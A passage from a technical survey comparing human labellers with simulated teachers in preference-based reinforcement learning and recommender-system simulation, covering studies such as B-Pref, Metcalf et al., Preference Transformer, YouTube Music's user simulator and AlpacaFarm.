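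The disagreements were probably not random. The students may have been reliable on clear cases and disagreed with the reward function on close ones, or had a slightly different idea of a good backflip. Either way, a Mistake teacher with ε = 0.4 would be a poor model of them. An answer that is wrong at random 40% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits of information, so 100 of them would carry about 3 bits, no more than three perfect answers, and the result would be remarkable.

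Cheng and colleagues argue that a method that works with several simulated teachers is more likely to work with real ones. They also say researchers need to study how B-Pref's noise differs from human noise, and to develop simulations closer to people.

Researchers still use B-Pref's teachers. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues want to serve many users with a few robot policies, because a manufacturer may have to validate each policy before selling it. Their method, PREC, groups users with similar preferences and trains one policy per group. They tested it on 30 simulated users, who rated clips as good or bad according to their own weights for features such as stability and energy efficiency.

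To make these users more realistic, Kim and colleagues adapted B-Pref's five flaws to good-or-bad ratings and applied one at random to each label. The two noise levels they used changed 16% and 28% of the labels. PREC generally served users better than the alternatives, including the least satisfied 30% of users, and this remained largely true with the added noise.

Mixing the flaws gives a broader test than only one would. But because the program picks a new flaw for each label, no user is consistently short-sighted or careless. PREC combines labels from similar users, which helps average out such noise. If a third of the users always judged clips by their last moments, PREC might group them by that habit instead of by what they wanted from the robot. Kim and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

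## The same clips labelled by people and by a reward function

Metcalf and colleagues compared people's labels with those of an exact oracle, measuring how often the two agreed and how well agents learned from each.

### Fifty votes on every pair

The robot was a simulated two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on labels from people, on labels from an exact oracle, and directly on the true reward. All agents trained for 500,000 steps. Those that learned from labels used a version of PEBBLE and received 100 labelled pairs in each of ten rounds, the last at step 190,000.

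The human labels came from a crowd-work platform, where 50 people voted on each pair. They could pick either clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell. The most common answer became the label, and the researchers discarded pairs for which it was "cannot tell". About 280,000 votes came from 2,033 people in 46 countries. The voters' instructions were taken from Christiano and colleagues for walking and written in the same style for the other tasks, so the voters too were applying a goal someone had given them.

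The agents explored for the first 10,000 steps without any labels, so they were all identical when the first round began. In that round, people and the oracle judged the same clips. After that, the groups of agents had learned from different labels, behaved differently and produced different clips, so only the first round isolates the effect of the labels.

| Task | Label agreement, first round | Return after first round: people / oracle | Return up to step 190,000: people / oracle | Return from step 190,000: people / oracle |
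|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The returns are normalised against an agent trained on the true reward for the same number of steps. After the first round, human labels produced better agents than the oracle's labels on all three tasks. Over all ten rounds the two kinds of label did about equally well, and after the last round the agents trained on the oracle's labels were ahead.

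### Why people did better at first

The oracle never labelled a pair equal in the first round, because two clips almost never earn exactly the same reward, but the crowd labelled a number of pairs equal. Metcalf and colleagues think these ties are why the human labels worked better. Early clips show a robot flailing more or less at random, and the oracle still picks a winner in every pair. As with B-Pref's Equal teacher, a tie keeps the learner from learning a large difference between two equally useless clips.

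Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs on which voters agreed most, the 100 on which they agreed least, and 100 random pairs. The normalised returns were 0.56, 0.49 and 0.87 respectively for walking, and 0.55, 0.44 and 0.66 for standing. Running was the only task in which the pairs with the most agreement did slightly better than random ones, at 1.08 against 1.01. In standing and walking, agents trained only on the clear cases did no better than those trained on the oracle's labels, so the advantage of human labels disappeared. A learner may need close cases as well as clear ones to estimate how much better one clip is than another.

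The experiment doesn't prove that ties were responsible, since the selected pairs also differed in the behaviour they showed. A more direct test would be to relabel the same pairs using an oracle with a threshold for ties, set to produce as many ties as the crowd did, and then train agents on the new labels.

### Why the oracle did better later

The last 310,000 steps of training, more than 60% of the total, came after the final round of labels. During this period, the agents trained on human labels improved on average in walking and running, but less than those trained on the oracle's labels. In standing, the human-trained agents stayed at about 0.6, while the oracle-trained agents rose to 0.96.

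Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people have more trouble than the oracle guiding an agent whose behaviour is already close to the target. When two robots both walk fairly well, a program can still detect a small difference in reward that a person can't see. On the walking task, people and the oracle did agree less often in the last two rounds, about when the two groups of agents began to diverge.

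But for standing and running, label agreement rose slightly near the end, and voters agreed more with one another as training went on. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when voters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If there were only two possible answers, each equally common, two random voters would agree 55% of the time at the first value and 73% at the second. If the comparisons had simply become too hard to judge, agreement should have fallen.

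Standing is the most puzzling case. By the eighth round, voters agreed strongly on most standing pairs, yet over the course of training the crowd matched the oracle less often on this task than on the other two. Careless mistakes would make voters disagree with one another as well as with the oracle. The voters probably shared either an idea of good standing that differed from the reward function's or a misperception of the clips. If their idea of standing differed, the agent's low return would partly reflect that difference.

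Something similar may have happened with walking. In one example of walking learned from human labels, both of the robot's feet leave the ground, which makes it a run. The labellers may not have noticed or may not have minded.

The gap in running, 0.60 against 0.53, is also harder to interpret than the other two. The reported spreads must include the agents' improvement over time, not just variation between seeds, so they don't show how likely a gap of 0.07 is to arise by chance. For standing with oracle labels, the spread is 0.19 up to step 190,000, 0.03 afterwards and 0.21 for the whole of training. If it measured only variation between seeds, the figure for the whole of training couldn't be higher than both of the others.

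### Why label agreement did not predict the result

In the first round, running had the lowest label agreement and the smallest difference between human-trained and oracle-trained agents. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labels don't need to agree closely for agents to perform alike. This is probably true in general, but the running result is weak evidence for it. These agents had trained on the learned reward for only 20,000 steps, and running takes longer to learn than standing. A score near 1 means that an agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward, which had probably made little progress. Good and bad labels can look equally effective when the agents being compared have learned little.

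A better reason to expect label agreement to be a poor guide is that it counts every disagreement the same. Suppose two labellers each disagree with the oracle on 25 pairs out of 100. The first disagrees on pairs whose rewards differ by 0.1, and the second on pairs where the robot falls over in one clip and the rewards differ by 20. Both have 75% agreement, but only the second labeller is likely to teach the robot to fall. The reward differences add up to 2.5 points for the first labeller and 500 for the second.

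Ties also lower label agreement, though they may be the most useful part of the human labels. The oracle never called a tie in the first round, so every human tie counted as a disagreement. If the crowd calls 20 of 100 pairs equal, agreement can't exceed 80%, even if people and the oracle pick the same clip in the other 80.

A disagreement can also help the agent, as it did with the Ant robot in 2017, but label agreement counts it as an error.

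A more informative measure would be how often people and the oracle agree on pairs with small, medium and large differences in reward, taken separately, with ties counted on their own. The votes Metcalf and colleagues collected would be enough to calculate it.

### What the ten seeds vary

Each average in the experiment covers ten seeds, but all ten used labels from the same pool of voters. Voters labelled up to 200 pairs per round, and the researchers drew ten random sets of 100 from those pairs. In the first round, 173 pairs had usable labels, so two sets shared about 58 pairs on average.

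The ten runs on each task must have shared a pool of labelled clips, so most agents learned largely from clips of other agents' behaviour. People cast 280,000 votes, close to the 300,000 needed to label one set of clips for each of the three tasks (ten rounds of 200 pairs per task, with 50 votes per pair). Separate clips for each run would have required three million votes.

The seeds varied the learner's random choices and which pairs were drawn from this pool. The voters' answers, the instructions and the pool stayed the same, so the average describes new learners trained on the same crowd's answers about the same clips.

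A majority vote of 50 people gives a stable label when opinion is lopsided, but not when it is nearly even. If 70% of the population would pick clip A, a crowd of 51 (an odd number, to rule out draws) would almost always choose A. If 55% would pick A, the crowd would choose B about 24% of the time, and a second crowd could easily reverse the label. Voters agreed little in the first round, so many of its labels were probably unstable.

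Suppose that replacing the crowd changes an agent's score with a standard deviation of 0.05, and replacing the seed changes it with a standard deviation of 0.10. The variation between ten runs with one crowd would suggest a standard error of 0.10/√10, or 0.032, but the true standard error, including variation between crowds, is √(0.05² + 0.10²/10), or 0.059. A single crowd's majority labels are not enough to estimate the standard deviation between crowds.

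A researcher could use the individual votes to estimate roughly how much results vary between crowds, without collecting new labels. They could divide the 50 voters on each pair into five groups of ten, take each group's majority and train separate agents on the five sets of first-round labels. Smaller groups have noisier majorities, so this would overstate the variation between crowds of 50, but it would show whether results depend more on the voters than on the random seeds.

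### When the teacher changes the ranking of methods

Metcalf and colleagues recommend synthetic labels for developing methods and testing their parts. However, they tested only one way of learning from labels, so their results show how an oracle changes that method's performance, but not whether the method that performs best with an oracle also performs best with people.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared three reward models under both kinds of teacher. The simplest model gives each moment of a clip a separate reward and adds them up. The second lets the reward at each moment depend on what happened earlier in the clip. The third, Preference Transformer, does this too and also learns how much each moment counts:

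value of a clip = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H·r_H

where r_t is the reward at step t, w_t is its weight and H is the number of steps. A large weight lets a fall decide the comparison even if it takes up only a few steps of a three-second clip.

The agents learned from fixed recordings of behaviour. For each set of recordings, people labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips, and an exact oracle provided the labels for a second set of experiments. The table shows each group's average over four sets of recordings, with eight runs each. Scores for the maze and the walking or hopping robots are percentages of an expert's performance, and scores for the robot arm are success rates.

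| Tasks | Teacher | Separate moments | With history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | Oracle | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Ant robot in a maze | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | Oracle | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Walking and hopping | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Oracle | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |

On the walking and hopping tasks, the model with history ranked first when the oracle labelled the clips, but Preference Transformer ranked first when people did. The two simpler models also did worse with people's labels than with the oracle's in all three groups. For walking and hopping, the oracle's labels alone would have given little reason to use the more complicated model.

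The change in ranking depends on one set of recordings, though. On that set, one of the two for hopping, Preference Transformer scored 39 with the oracle and 69 with people, and its scores varied widely between runs both times. Without that set, Preference Transformer averages 94 with the oracle, compared with 85 for the model with history, so it ranks first with both the oracle and people.

Averages can also hide the effect of changing the teacher, because gains on one set of recordings can nearly cancel losses on another. In the maze, Preference Transformer averaged about 50 with either kind of label. But on one set of recordings from the large maze, its score rose from 23 with the oracle's labels to 42 with people's labels, and on the other it fell from 45 to 20.

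Kim and colleagues also compared the answers pair by pair and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In one pair, the oracle preferred the ant robot closer to the goal, while the person preferred the other because the first had flipped over. They warn that tests with an oracle can be misleading and call for new benchmarks.

The researchers labelled the clips themselves. They argue that experts give cleaner labels than crowd workers and are closer to how such systems would work in practice. But they also knew the idea behind their model, that people judge clips by their remarkable moments. Their instructions for the walking robot were to mark down a clip in which the robot was about to fall, even if it had travelled further. Such labels suit a model that gives extra weight to critical moments, so its advantage might be smaller with labels from a crowd given shorter instructions.

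### The same labels in different hands

The effect of changing the teacher also depends on the algorithm that trains the agent on the inferred reward. Two of the methods in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* use Preference Transformer as their reward model. One of them, PT+CQL, trains the agent with the algorithm CQL and did much worse with an oracle than with people. The other uses IQL, and changing the teacher made little difference to it. The reward model was the same, so the difference must come from how the two algorithms use its predictions. Simulator bias therefore depends on the whole learning system, and a measurement made with one algorithm may not hold for another.

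This study reused the human labels for walking and hopping that Kim and colleagues published, so the two laboratories' results can be compared. With the IQL version, Kim and colleagues scored 85 on one set of hopping recordings and 71 on one set of walking recordings, while this study scored 60 and 43. These gaps of 25 and 28 points are as large as many of the differences between human and oracle labels, even though the people, clips and answers were the same. On two other sets, the laboratories' results were almost identical.

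Both of the lower scores come from five runs that varied very widely, so chance may explain much of the gap. Differences between the two implementations could also matter. To measure the effect of the teacher, researchers should therefore run both conditions with the same code rather than compare new oracle results with published human ones.

The later study left out the ant maze, citing a crucial bug in the benchmark's implementation. Kim and colleagues used the maze with both teachers, so the bug would have affected both sets of results, though perhaps not equally.

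### Studies that found little difference

Other studies found that human and synthetic labels gave similar results. One of them, *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), uses an agent in which one part proposes intermediate goals and another tries to reach them. People compare the proposed goals, so their choices affect where the agent tries to go but not how it moves. Zhou and colleagues tested human labels on two tasks, pushing a block with a robot arm and finding a way through four rooms. People disagreed with the synthetic labels on 10% to 20% of the comparisons, but agents learned at similar speeds with either kind of label. The researchers conclude that synthetic labels could replace human ones in their other experiments.

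The human-labelled result comes from one seed and the synthetic result from five, so this comparison has the same weakness as the 2017 Atari experiments. A moderate number of wrong labels may also make little difference on these tasks, since adding many more labels made little difference in another test. Agents without any feedback needed about 3,500 episodes to succeed consistently. Ten labels every 100 episodes reduced this to about 1,800, and 50 labels every 25 episodes, twenty times as many per episode, reduced it only to about 1,400.

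The comparisons were also simpler than judging a video. For the four rooms, people looked at circles on a map and chose the more useful position. The synthetic labels came from a formula that the researchers had written to lead the agent from room to room. Both sets of labels addressed nearly the same question about a route, so they were less likely to differ than labels for whether a robot walks well.

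*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that agents trained on simulated ratings did slightly better than agents trained on human ones at Reacher, a task in which a robot arm has to touch a target and stay there. The paper's method, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, predicts a reward for each clip and adjusts its predictions until they put the clips in the same order as the ratings. Of the eight people who took part, seven rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of the one-legged Hopper.

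This is more convincing than a comparison based on one labeller, because the researchers trained five reward models for each participant and reported each participant's results separately. Participants used between four and 12 rating classes. R4 works despite this variation because it uses only the order of the classes, so one person's 3 out of 4 doesn't have to mean the same thing as another's 8 out of 12.

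The paper also proves that if a clip's rating varies at random, R4 learns from the clip's average rating. It can therefore still find the right order when individual ratings are often wrong, but it fails when a worse clip gets a higher rating on average.

The instructions made such failures less likely. For Reacher, they ranked staying near the target highest, followed by reaching it several times, reaching it once and leaving, and never getting close. This order largely follows the score. Seven of the eight participants also worked or studied in computing, including three in reinforcement learning. The small gap is therefore mainly evidence about informed people applying a clear standard.

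Many methods have not had even a study of this size. The same paper cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor (2025) of preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024. Developers had tested fewer than half of these algorithms with people other than themselves. Preference Transformer's human labels, for example, would not count as such a test because its developers provided them.

### Judging what an agent could have done

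Most of these studies treat the clip with the higher total reward as the better one, as the oracle does. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much worse the agent did than it could have done.

Suppose a robot starts six steps from a goal, gets 10 points for reaching it and loses 1 point for every step. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal, and in another it takes three steps away. It doesn't reach the goal in either clip, so both have a total reward of −3. An exact oracle rates them equal, and a simulated Bradley–Terry user who compares total rewards picks each of them 50% of the time, but almost any person would prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal.

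To calculate regret, let V be the most reward the robot can still earn from a given position. In a world without chance events,

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

At the start, V is 4. After three steps towards the goal it is 10 − 3 = 7, so the regret is 4 − (−3 + 7) = 0. After three steps away, the goal is nine steps off and V is 1, so the regret is 4 − (−3 + 1) = 6. If people follow the Bradley–Terry rule but compare regrets, with β = 1, the chance that they prefer the first clip is

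1 / (1 + e^(−(6 − 0))) = 0.998

The two rules can also disagree when both robots are doing well. Suppose a second robot starts three steps from the goal and reaches it during the clip. Its total reward is 10 − 3 = 7, compared with −3 for the robot that starts six steps away and takes three steps in the right direction. Someone who adds up rewards would pick the second robot more than 99.99% of the time, because it started closer to the goal. Both robots have a regret of 0, so someone who judges by regret would call them equal.

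Regret may therefore explain some of the disagreements in the other studies. A flipped ant probably can't reach the goal, so V is low however close it is, and a person judging by regret would prefer the ant that is still on its feet. In Metcalf and colleagues' first round, people might have favoured movements that could lead to standing but hadn't yet earned much reward. Later, they might have called two good walkers equal when one had merely started its clip at a higher speed. Ties became more common for walking and running after step 110,000, although they declined again for a time before the last round. Neither study tested regret, so these are only possible explanations.

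Kim and colleagues instead explain the flipped ant by proposing that people give extra weight to a critical moment such as the flip. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing people pairs of clips with the same starting position, ending position and total reward, but different events in between. In one clip a robot might stumble badly and recover, while in the other it moves steadily. Both clips have the same regret, so the regret model predicts a 50–50 split. If people consistently prefer the steady robot, they are reacting to the stumble itself.

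One objection to the regret model is that it assumes people know what the best possible behaviour would achieve. Someone who doesn't realise that there is a wall between the robot and the goal will approve of three steps into a dead end. Those steps have high regret, but the person perceives none. The model may therefore fit experts better than beginners, and fit beginners better in simple tasks than in complex ones.

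It also makes learning harder. To interpret an answer, the learner needs V for every reward function it considers, so it must work out the best behaviour under each one. Kim and colleagues note that the method of Knox and colleagues relies on several assumptions to do this, including successor features (stored predictions of where a way of behaving will lead), and that the work used simple grid worlds. People's answers there did differ from those of a teacher that follows the reward, but V is much easier to calculate on a grid than for a walking robot.

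V is easier to obtain for a simulated user because the experimenter already knows the reward. Researchers who report normalised returns have to train an agent on the true reward anyway, and many learning algorithms estimate V or something close to it during training. An oracle could use these estimates to compare regrets. Metcalf and colleagues' votes would then show which oracle agrees with people more often, and in which rounds.

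### Feedback that changes as the agent improves

The regret model still gives the same answer to the same pair every time. A person's reaction may also depend on how well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) study this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where "policy" means the agent's current way of behaving. Someone teaching a dog to sit may at first praise it for bending its legs but expect a full sit a week later, whereas a fixed oracle would give the same behaviour the same reward both times.

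A trainer who praises improvement can mislead a learner that treats praise as a measure of quality. Suppose an agent's performance rises from 2 to 5 and then stays at 5. The trainer gives 3 units of praise for the rise and none afterwards. The learner will conclude that the second performance of 5 was worse than the first, and may abandon behaviour that the trainer is happy with.

Comparisons are less vulnerable to a change of standard, because the person judges both clips at once and by the same standard. But a change can still affect when a person calls a tie. Early in training, two clips of a robot on the floor may look equally bad. A person who has watched the robot for hours may notice that one clip shows the robot's first attempt to get up.

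R4 allows for changing standards in its simulated experiments, where agents receive ratings as they train. Early in training, when most behaviour is poor, the simulated rater uses several classes to distinguish bad clips from worse ones. As the agent improves, the rater merges these into a single low class and adds new classes for better behaviour. Participants in the human study could also extend their scales, for example by giving a −1 to a clip worse than any they had rated 0. However, they rated a fixed collection of clips, so they could not adjust their ratings to an agent that was learning from them.

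Metcalf and colleagues' crowd wasn't teaching an agent in this sense either. The average voter judged 138 of about 6,000 pairs, and the majority vote combined the answers of 50 people who had each seen a different selection. Individual voters may have developed their own standards, but few could have followed one agent from its first movements to its last. To measure the effect, researchers would need to have the same person teach an agent throughout its training, and show that person some of the early pairs again near the end to see whether the answers had changed.

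## YouTube: a user simulator checked against live experiments

A company that already runs a service can fit a simulator to records of its users' behaviour, use it to predict the effect of a change, and then test the prediction by making the change. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues did this for YouTube Music in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024). When people join the service, the app shows them a scrolling list of musical artists. They tap the ones they like and press "Done" when they want to stop. Hsu and colleagues compared policies, or rules for choosing which artists to show next based on the user's answers so far.

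The app asks about artists rather than songs because there are far too many songs, and newcomers will answer only a few questions. *Preference Elicitation for Music Recommendations* (Meshi, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as quickly learning a rough picture of someone's tastes.

### One chance per newcomer

Companies usually compare policies with an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. These tests are riskier with newcomers than with existing users, who may get a better song recommendation tomorrow if today's is bad. Each person joins only once, and someone who gives up while joining may never come back.

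The effects are also small, so an experiment needs many newcomers. In one of Hsu and colleagues' comparisons, with 500,000 real users, the 95% interval was about 1.2 percentage points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to half a point either side would take almost six times as many users.

### How the simulator works

Hsu and colleagues fitted the simulator to logs of people who had joined through an earlier version of the process and gone on to use the service. They took the artists each person listened to most in the following weeks as that person's true tastes. A simulated session then runs as follows:

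1. The program draws a country and a type of device, with the frequencies found in the logs. A neural network then adds favourite artists one at a time, taking into account those it has already drawn.
2. The policy under test picks an artist to show.
3. A second network calculates the probability that this user selects the artist and the probability that the user carries on. The program draws both answers at random.
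4. The policy takes the answer into account and picks another artist, until the simulated user stops.

The second network can generate answers to questions that nobody in the logs was asked, because it receives each artist as a list of numbers (an embedding) that places similar artists close together. A simulated fan of one folk singer is therefore likely to select another, even if the logs never show the two in that order. The logs support this assumption, since people selected an artist more often the closer that artist was to the ones they later played.

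The network also receives the user's earlier answers, the number of artists selected so far and the number already seen. A simulated user can therefore become less willing to continue as the session goes on.

Later listening is an imperfect record of taste because the answers people give when they join influence what the service recommends, and so what they play. Hsu and colleagues expect this effect to shrink as people search and explore for themselves. People who abandoned the service soon after joining are a harder problem because they left little listening data. The simulator probably underrepresents them, although they are the people a bad policy is most likely to drive away.

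Each simulated user gets a test account, and its answers go to the same production software and catalogue that serve the app. A separate store holds these answers so that they don't affect recommendations for real people. A simulated user looks at one artist at a time and never goes back, whereas a real screen shows several at once. This simplification is less realistic on a computer than on a phone, so the study covers only mobile devices.

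### Predicting the effect of a new policy

The first test used a simulator trained only on logs of an older policy. It evaluated a new policy that estimated how likely a new user was to select each artist and favoured the likely ones. Hsu and colleagues simulated 200,000 users, ran a live experiment, and sampled the logs after the policy launched. The table shows the change from the old policy, with 95% intervals, in the number of artists selected and the number shown before the user stopped.

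| Source | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came within a quarter of a point of the post-launch result on both measures. For selections, this was partly luck, since combining the two intervals gives a difference of 0.2 points, plus or minus 1.9. The data are therefore compatible with a simulator bias larger than the effect. The result for artists shown is stronger, because both intervals exclude zero and the simulation predicted the correct direction.

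The post-launch figures compare newcomers after the launch with newcomers before it, assuming nothing else had changed. The comparison wasn't randomised, and with effects of about 1%, a small change in who was joining could affect the results.

Hsu and colleagues count the simulation's narrow intervals as a major advantage over the live experiment. But the number of users explains only part of the difference. Judging by the post-launch figures, 134,000 people should give an interval of about 2.3 points either side for selections, but the live experiment's interval was about 4 points either side. The two groups may have been of unequal size, or the intervals may have been calculated differently. The simulation's intervals also don't account for simulator bias, and Hsu and colleagues don't report retraining the simulator and repeating the simulation, which would show how much its predictions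 vary.

The simulated numbers of artists selected and shown per session also closely matched the logs after launch. This is weak evidence that the simulator responds correctly to a new policy, because the policy changed the averages by only about 1%, so a simulator unaffected by the policy change would have matched almost as well. The simulator's predictions of individual selections are more informative. They were about as accurate under the new policy (0.760) as in its training data (0.763).

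### Agreement on order and agreement on size

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still mispredict how much they differ. Suppose the true effects of three policies on selections are −1%, 0% and 2%, and a simulator triples every effect and adds one point. It predicts −2%, 1% and 7%. The order is right, which is enough for choosing the best policy, but a company deciding whether the improvement justifies the engineering work would expect a 7% gain when the true gain is 2%.

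Hsu and colleagues tested order with policies that score each artist by

score = probability of selection + λ × gain in coverage

where coverage measures how much of the range of music the questions have explored. Suppose one artist has a 30% chance of selection and a coverage gain of 0.2, and another has 25% and 0.6. With λ = 0.1 the first scores higher, 0.32 against 0.31. With λ = 0.2 the second does, 0.37 against 0.34.

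The production system used λ = 0.1. The researchers simulated nine other values and picked the two with the largest gains in selections, 0.05 and 0.2. They ran these in a large live experiment alongside 0.001, which had been neutral in simulation. The table gives percentage changes from λ = 0.1.

| λ | Selected: simulation | Selected: live | Shown: simulation | Shown: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
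| 0.001 | +0.07 ± 3.42 | −0.12 ± 1.88 | +0.75 ± 0.83 | −0.29 ± 0.72 |
| 0.05 | +0.84 ± 3.16 | +0.75 ± 1.22 | +0.47 ± 0.70 | −0.29 ± 0.89 |
| 0.2 | +2.35 ± 3.32 | +0.79 ± 1.98 | +0.50 ± 0.83 | +0.30 ± 1.13 |

For selections, the simulation and the live experiment ranked the three policies in the same order. A random ranking would match one time in six, and the live results for 0.2 and 0.05 are only 0.04 points apart, so the true order is unknown. When the researchers split the live data into three periods, each period gave a different order, and only one matched the order from the full data. They take this to suggest that a large simulation may rank policies better than a small live experiment, but the order would also be expected to vary if the policies were practically tied.

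The simulated gain was close to the live gain for 0.05 but three times as large for 0.2. Some of that excess probably comes from selecting the policy with the highest simulated gain. Even if all nine policies were equally good, the highest of nine estimates this noisy would show a gain of roughly two points. Simulating more users would have reduced this problem.

The simulation did worse on the number of artists shown. It predicted increases for all three policies, but the live experiment found slight decreases for two. It also ranked 0.001 first, whereas 0.2 had the highest live figure. The paper lists 0.2 last in the live order, but this contradicts its numbers. The differences are within the margin of error, so they neither prove the simulator wrong nor support its ranking.

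In another test, Hsu and colleagues simulated three new versions of the model that predicts selections, then ran a live test of only the one that did best in simulation. The simulation predicted a 1.15% gain in the rate at which users select the artists they see. The live gain was 2.06%, with an interval from 0.20% to 3.92%, and the company launched that version. The simulation had found an improvement, but it may not have found the best version, since the other two were never tested live.

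### Why prediction could work here

The task suits a simulator fitted to logs. A newcomer can only select or skip an artist and continue or stop, and the service records every answer. The researchers wanted to predict counts of those answers, so the simulator didn't have to infer a hidden reward. They modelled the simulated newcomers' tastes on those of real people who had recently joined the service, rather than drawing preferences at random.

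Hsu and colleagues say that success requires varied behaviour in the logs and a new policy that does not differ radically from the old one. Both policies in the first test showed artists in the same kind of list. The simulator could not answer a different kind of question, such as whether someone prefers jazz to folk.

Even within the same format, the live experiments left out the policies that the simulation rated worst. The simulation predicted 2.12% fewer selections with λ = 10, a much larger difference from λ = 0.2 than any the researchers checked. Trying such a policy on a few newcomers would have tested the ranking better, though it would have left those newcomers worse off. Hsu and colleagues point out that mistakes about rejected policies are harder to correct. If a simulator overrates a policy, the live experiment will reveal the mistake, but a good policy that the simulator underrates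 may never be tested live.

The simulated favourites don't change during a session, and the logs come from a particular period. The study doesn't test how quickly predictions become outdated when musical tastes change.

It also doesn't show whether people were happier with the service. A policy that shows only famous artists might collect many selections while learning little about anyone's particular tastes. The simulated users can go on to the app's home page, but the results cover only what happens while they are joining. To measure satisfaction, the researchers would need to predict how much people listen weeks later, or ask people directly.

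### Comparisons at other companies

All the authors work for Google or its subsidiary YouTube, and they evaluated their own company's system with private logs, so outsiders can't repeat the test. They were candid about several weaknesses, though, and published the ranking that failed as well as the one that matched.

Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, had made a similar comparison at Spotify. They trained their user model on sessions in which songs played in random order, so it didn't depend on how one earlier policy had ordered them. They then compared four ways of ordering a playlist, both in simulation and in a week-long live test with 2 million users. In both, random order did worst, ranking songs by similarity to the user's tastes came next, and two more sophisticated methods nearly tied for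 first. These policies varied more than those in the YouTube study, which makes the agreement between the simulated and live rankings more convincing. Still, there were only four policies, and random order was easy to place. The researchers also rescaled the simulated scores to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison gives little evidence that the simulator can predict the size of the differences between policies.

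A simulator can correctly predict which policy will do better but badly misjudge by how much. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) had eight simulators predict how much higher the click rate would be under one ranking policy than another on a large shopping platform. All eight picked the right policy, but their predicted effects ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the real one. Five simulators trained for shopping underestimated the effect, and two large general-purpose language models overestimated it. The researchers' own simulator, trained on shopping logs, came closest, at 0.71 times the real effect. The test covered only one pair of policies, so a different simulator might be the most accurate on another pair.

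*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) provides a better test because it covers more past experiments. It used a language model to simulate real Amazon customers in 67 marketing tests, and predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time. Always predicting a positive effect would have been right 57% of the time, and the researchers estimate that repeating the real tests would reproduce the original direction only 69% of the time. They conclude that the result isn't clear evidence that the simulator can predict direction.

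The simulator also greatly overestimated the effects. To correct this, Hut and Masoero compared simulated and real behaviour from before each test and adjusted the simulator's output to fit. On 16 of the tests, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77. Since most of the real effects were small, a forecast of no effect might also have done well, but they don't report that comparison.

Their simulated customers each saw both versions of an advertisement. This reduced the standard error by a factor of 2.4 on average, as much as simulating nearly six times as many customers would. Hsu and colleagues could have tried the same pairing to narrow their wide intervals for λ.

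Language models can also underestimate effects. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026), a language model's uncorrected answers recovered only 39% of the human effect in a collection of past experiments from the website Upworthy. A company therefore can't correct predicted effect sizes by dividing them all by a standard factor. It needs some human results from a similar setting to calibrate the simulator.

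These researchers, too, mostly work for companies that would benefit from cheaper experiments. Zhao and colleagues, who include university researchers and Alibaba employees, have released their code and data, so outsiders can test other simulators on the same shopping platform.

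## Language models standing in for people who rate answers

Developers of chat models often collect preferences by paying people to read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced these people with language models and checked whether this changed which training method came out best.

### Thirteen simulated annotators

Dubois and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), and trained it on 10,000 example answers. The trained model then wrote two replies to each of 10,000 new instructions. Both crowd workers and a pool of 13 simulated annotators compared the two replies.

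The 13 simulated annotators were prompts for OpenAI models, five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for the older Davinci003. The prompts differed in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many pairs of replies the model judged at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts asked the model to prefer long or short replies. The program shuffled the two replies in each pair because the models tended to pick whichever came first.

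For the training labels, the researchers also reversed 25% of the choices at random. People disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, and a pool without this inconsistency led to different conclusions about training, as described below. The program did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which contradict the annotator half the time, so only the remaining labels cost money.

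A thousand comparisons cost $300 with crowd workers, $12 with the simulated pool and $6 with the coin tosses. The whole training set costs $3,000 with crowd workers and $60 with the coin tosses.

From 34 crowd workers who applied, Dubois and colleagues kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test questions. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This is a reasonable way to catch a careless worker, but removing people for disagreeing with a language model slightly favours the simulator in any comparison with those who remain.

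### Agreement on pairs and on training methods

The simulated pool agreed with the majority of three crowd workers on 65% of pairs, about as often as a single crowd worker agreed with the majority of three others (66%).

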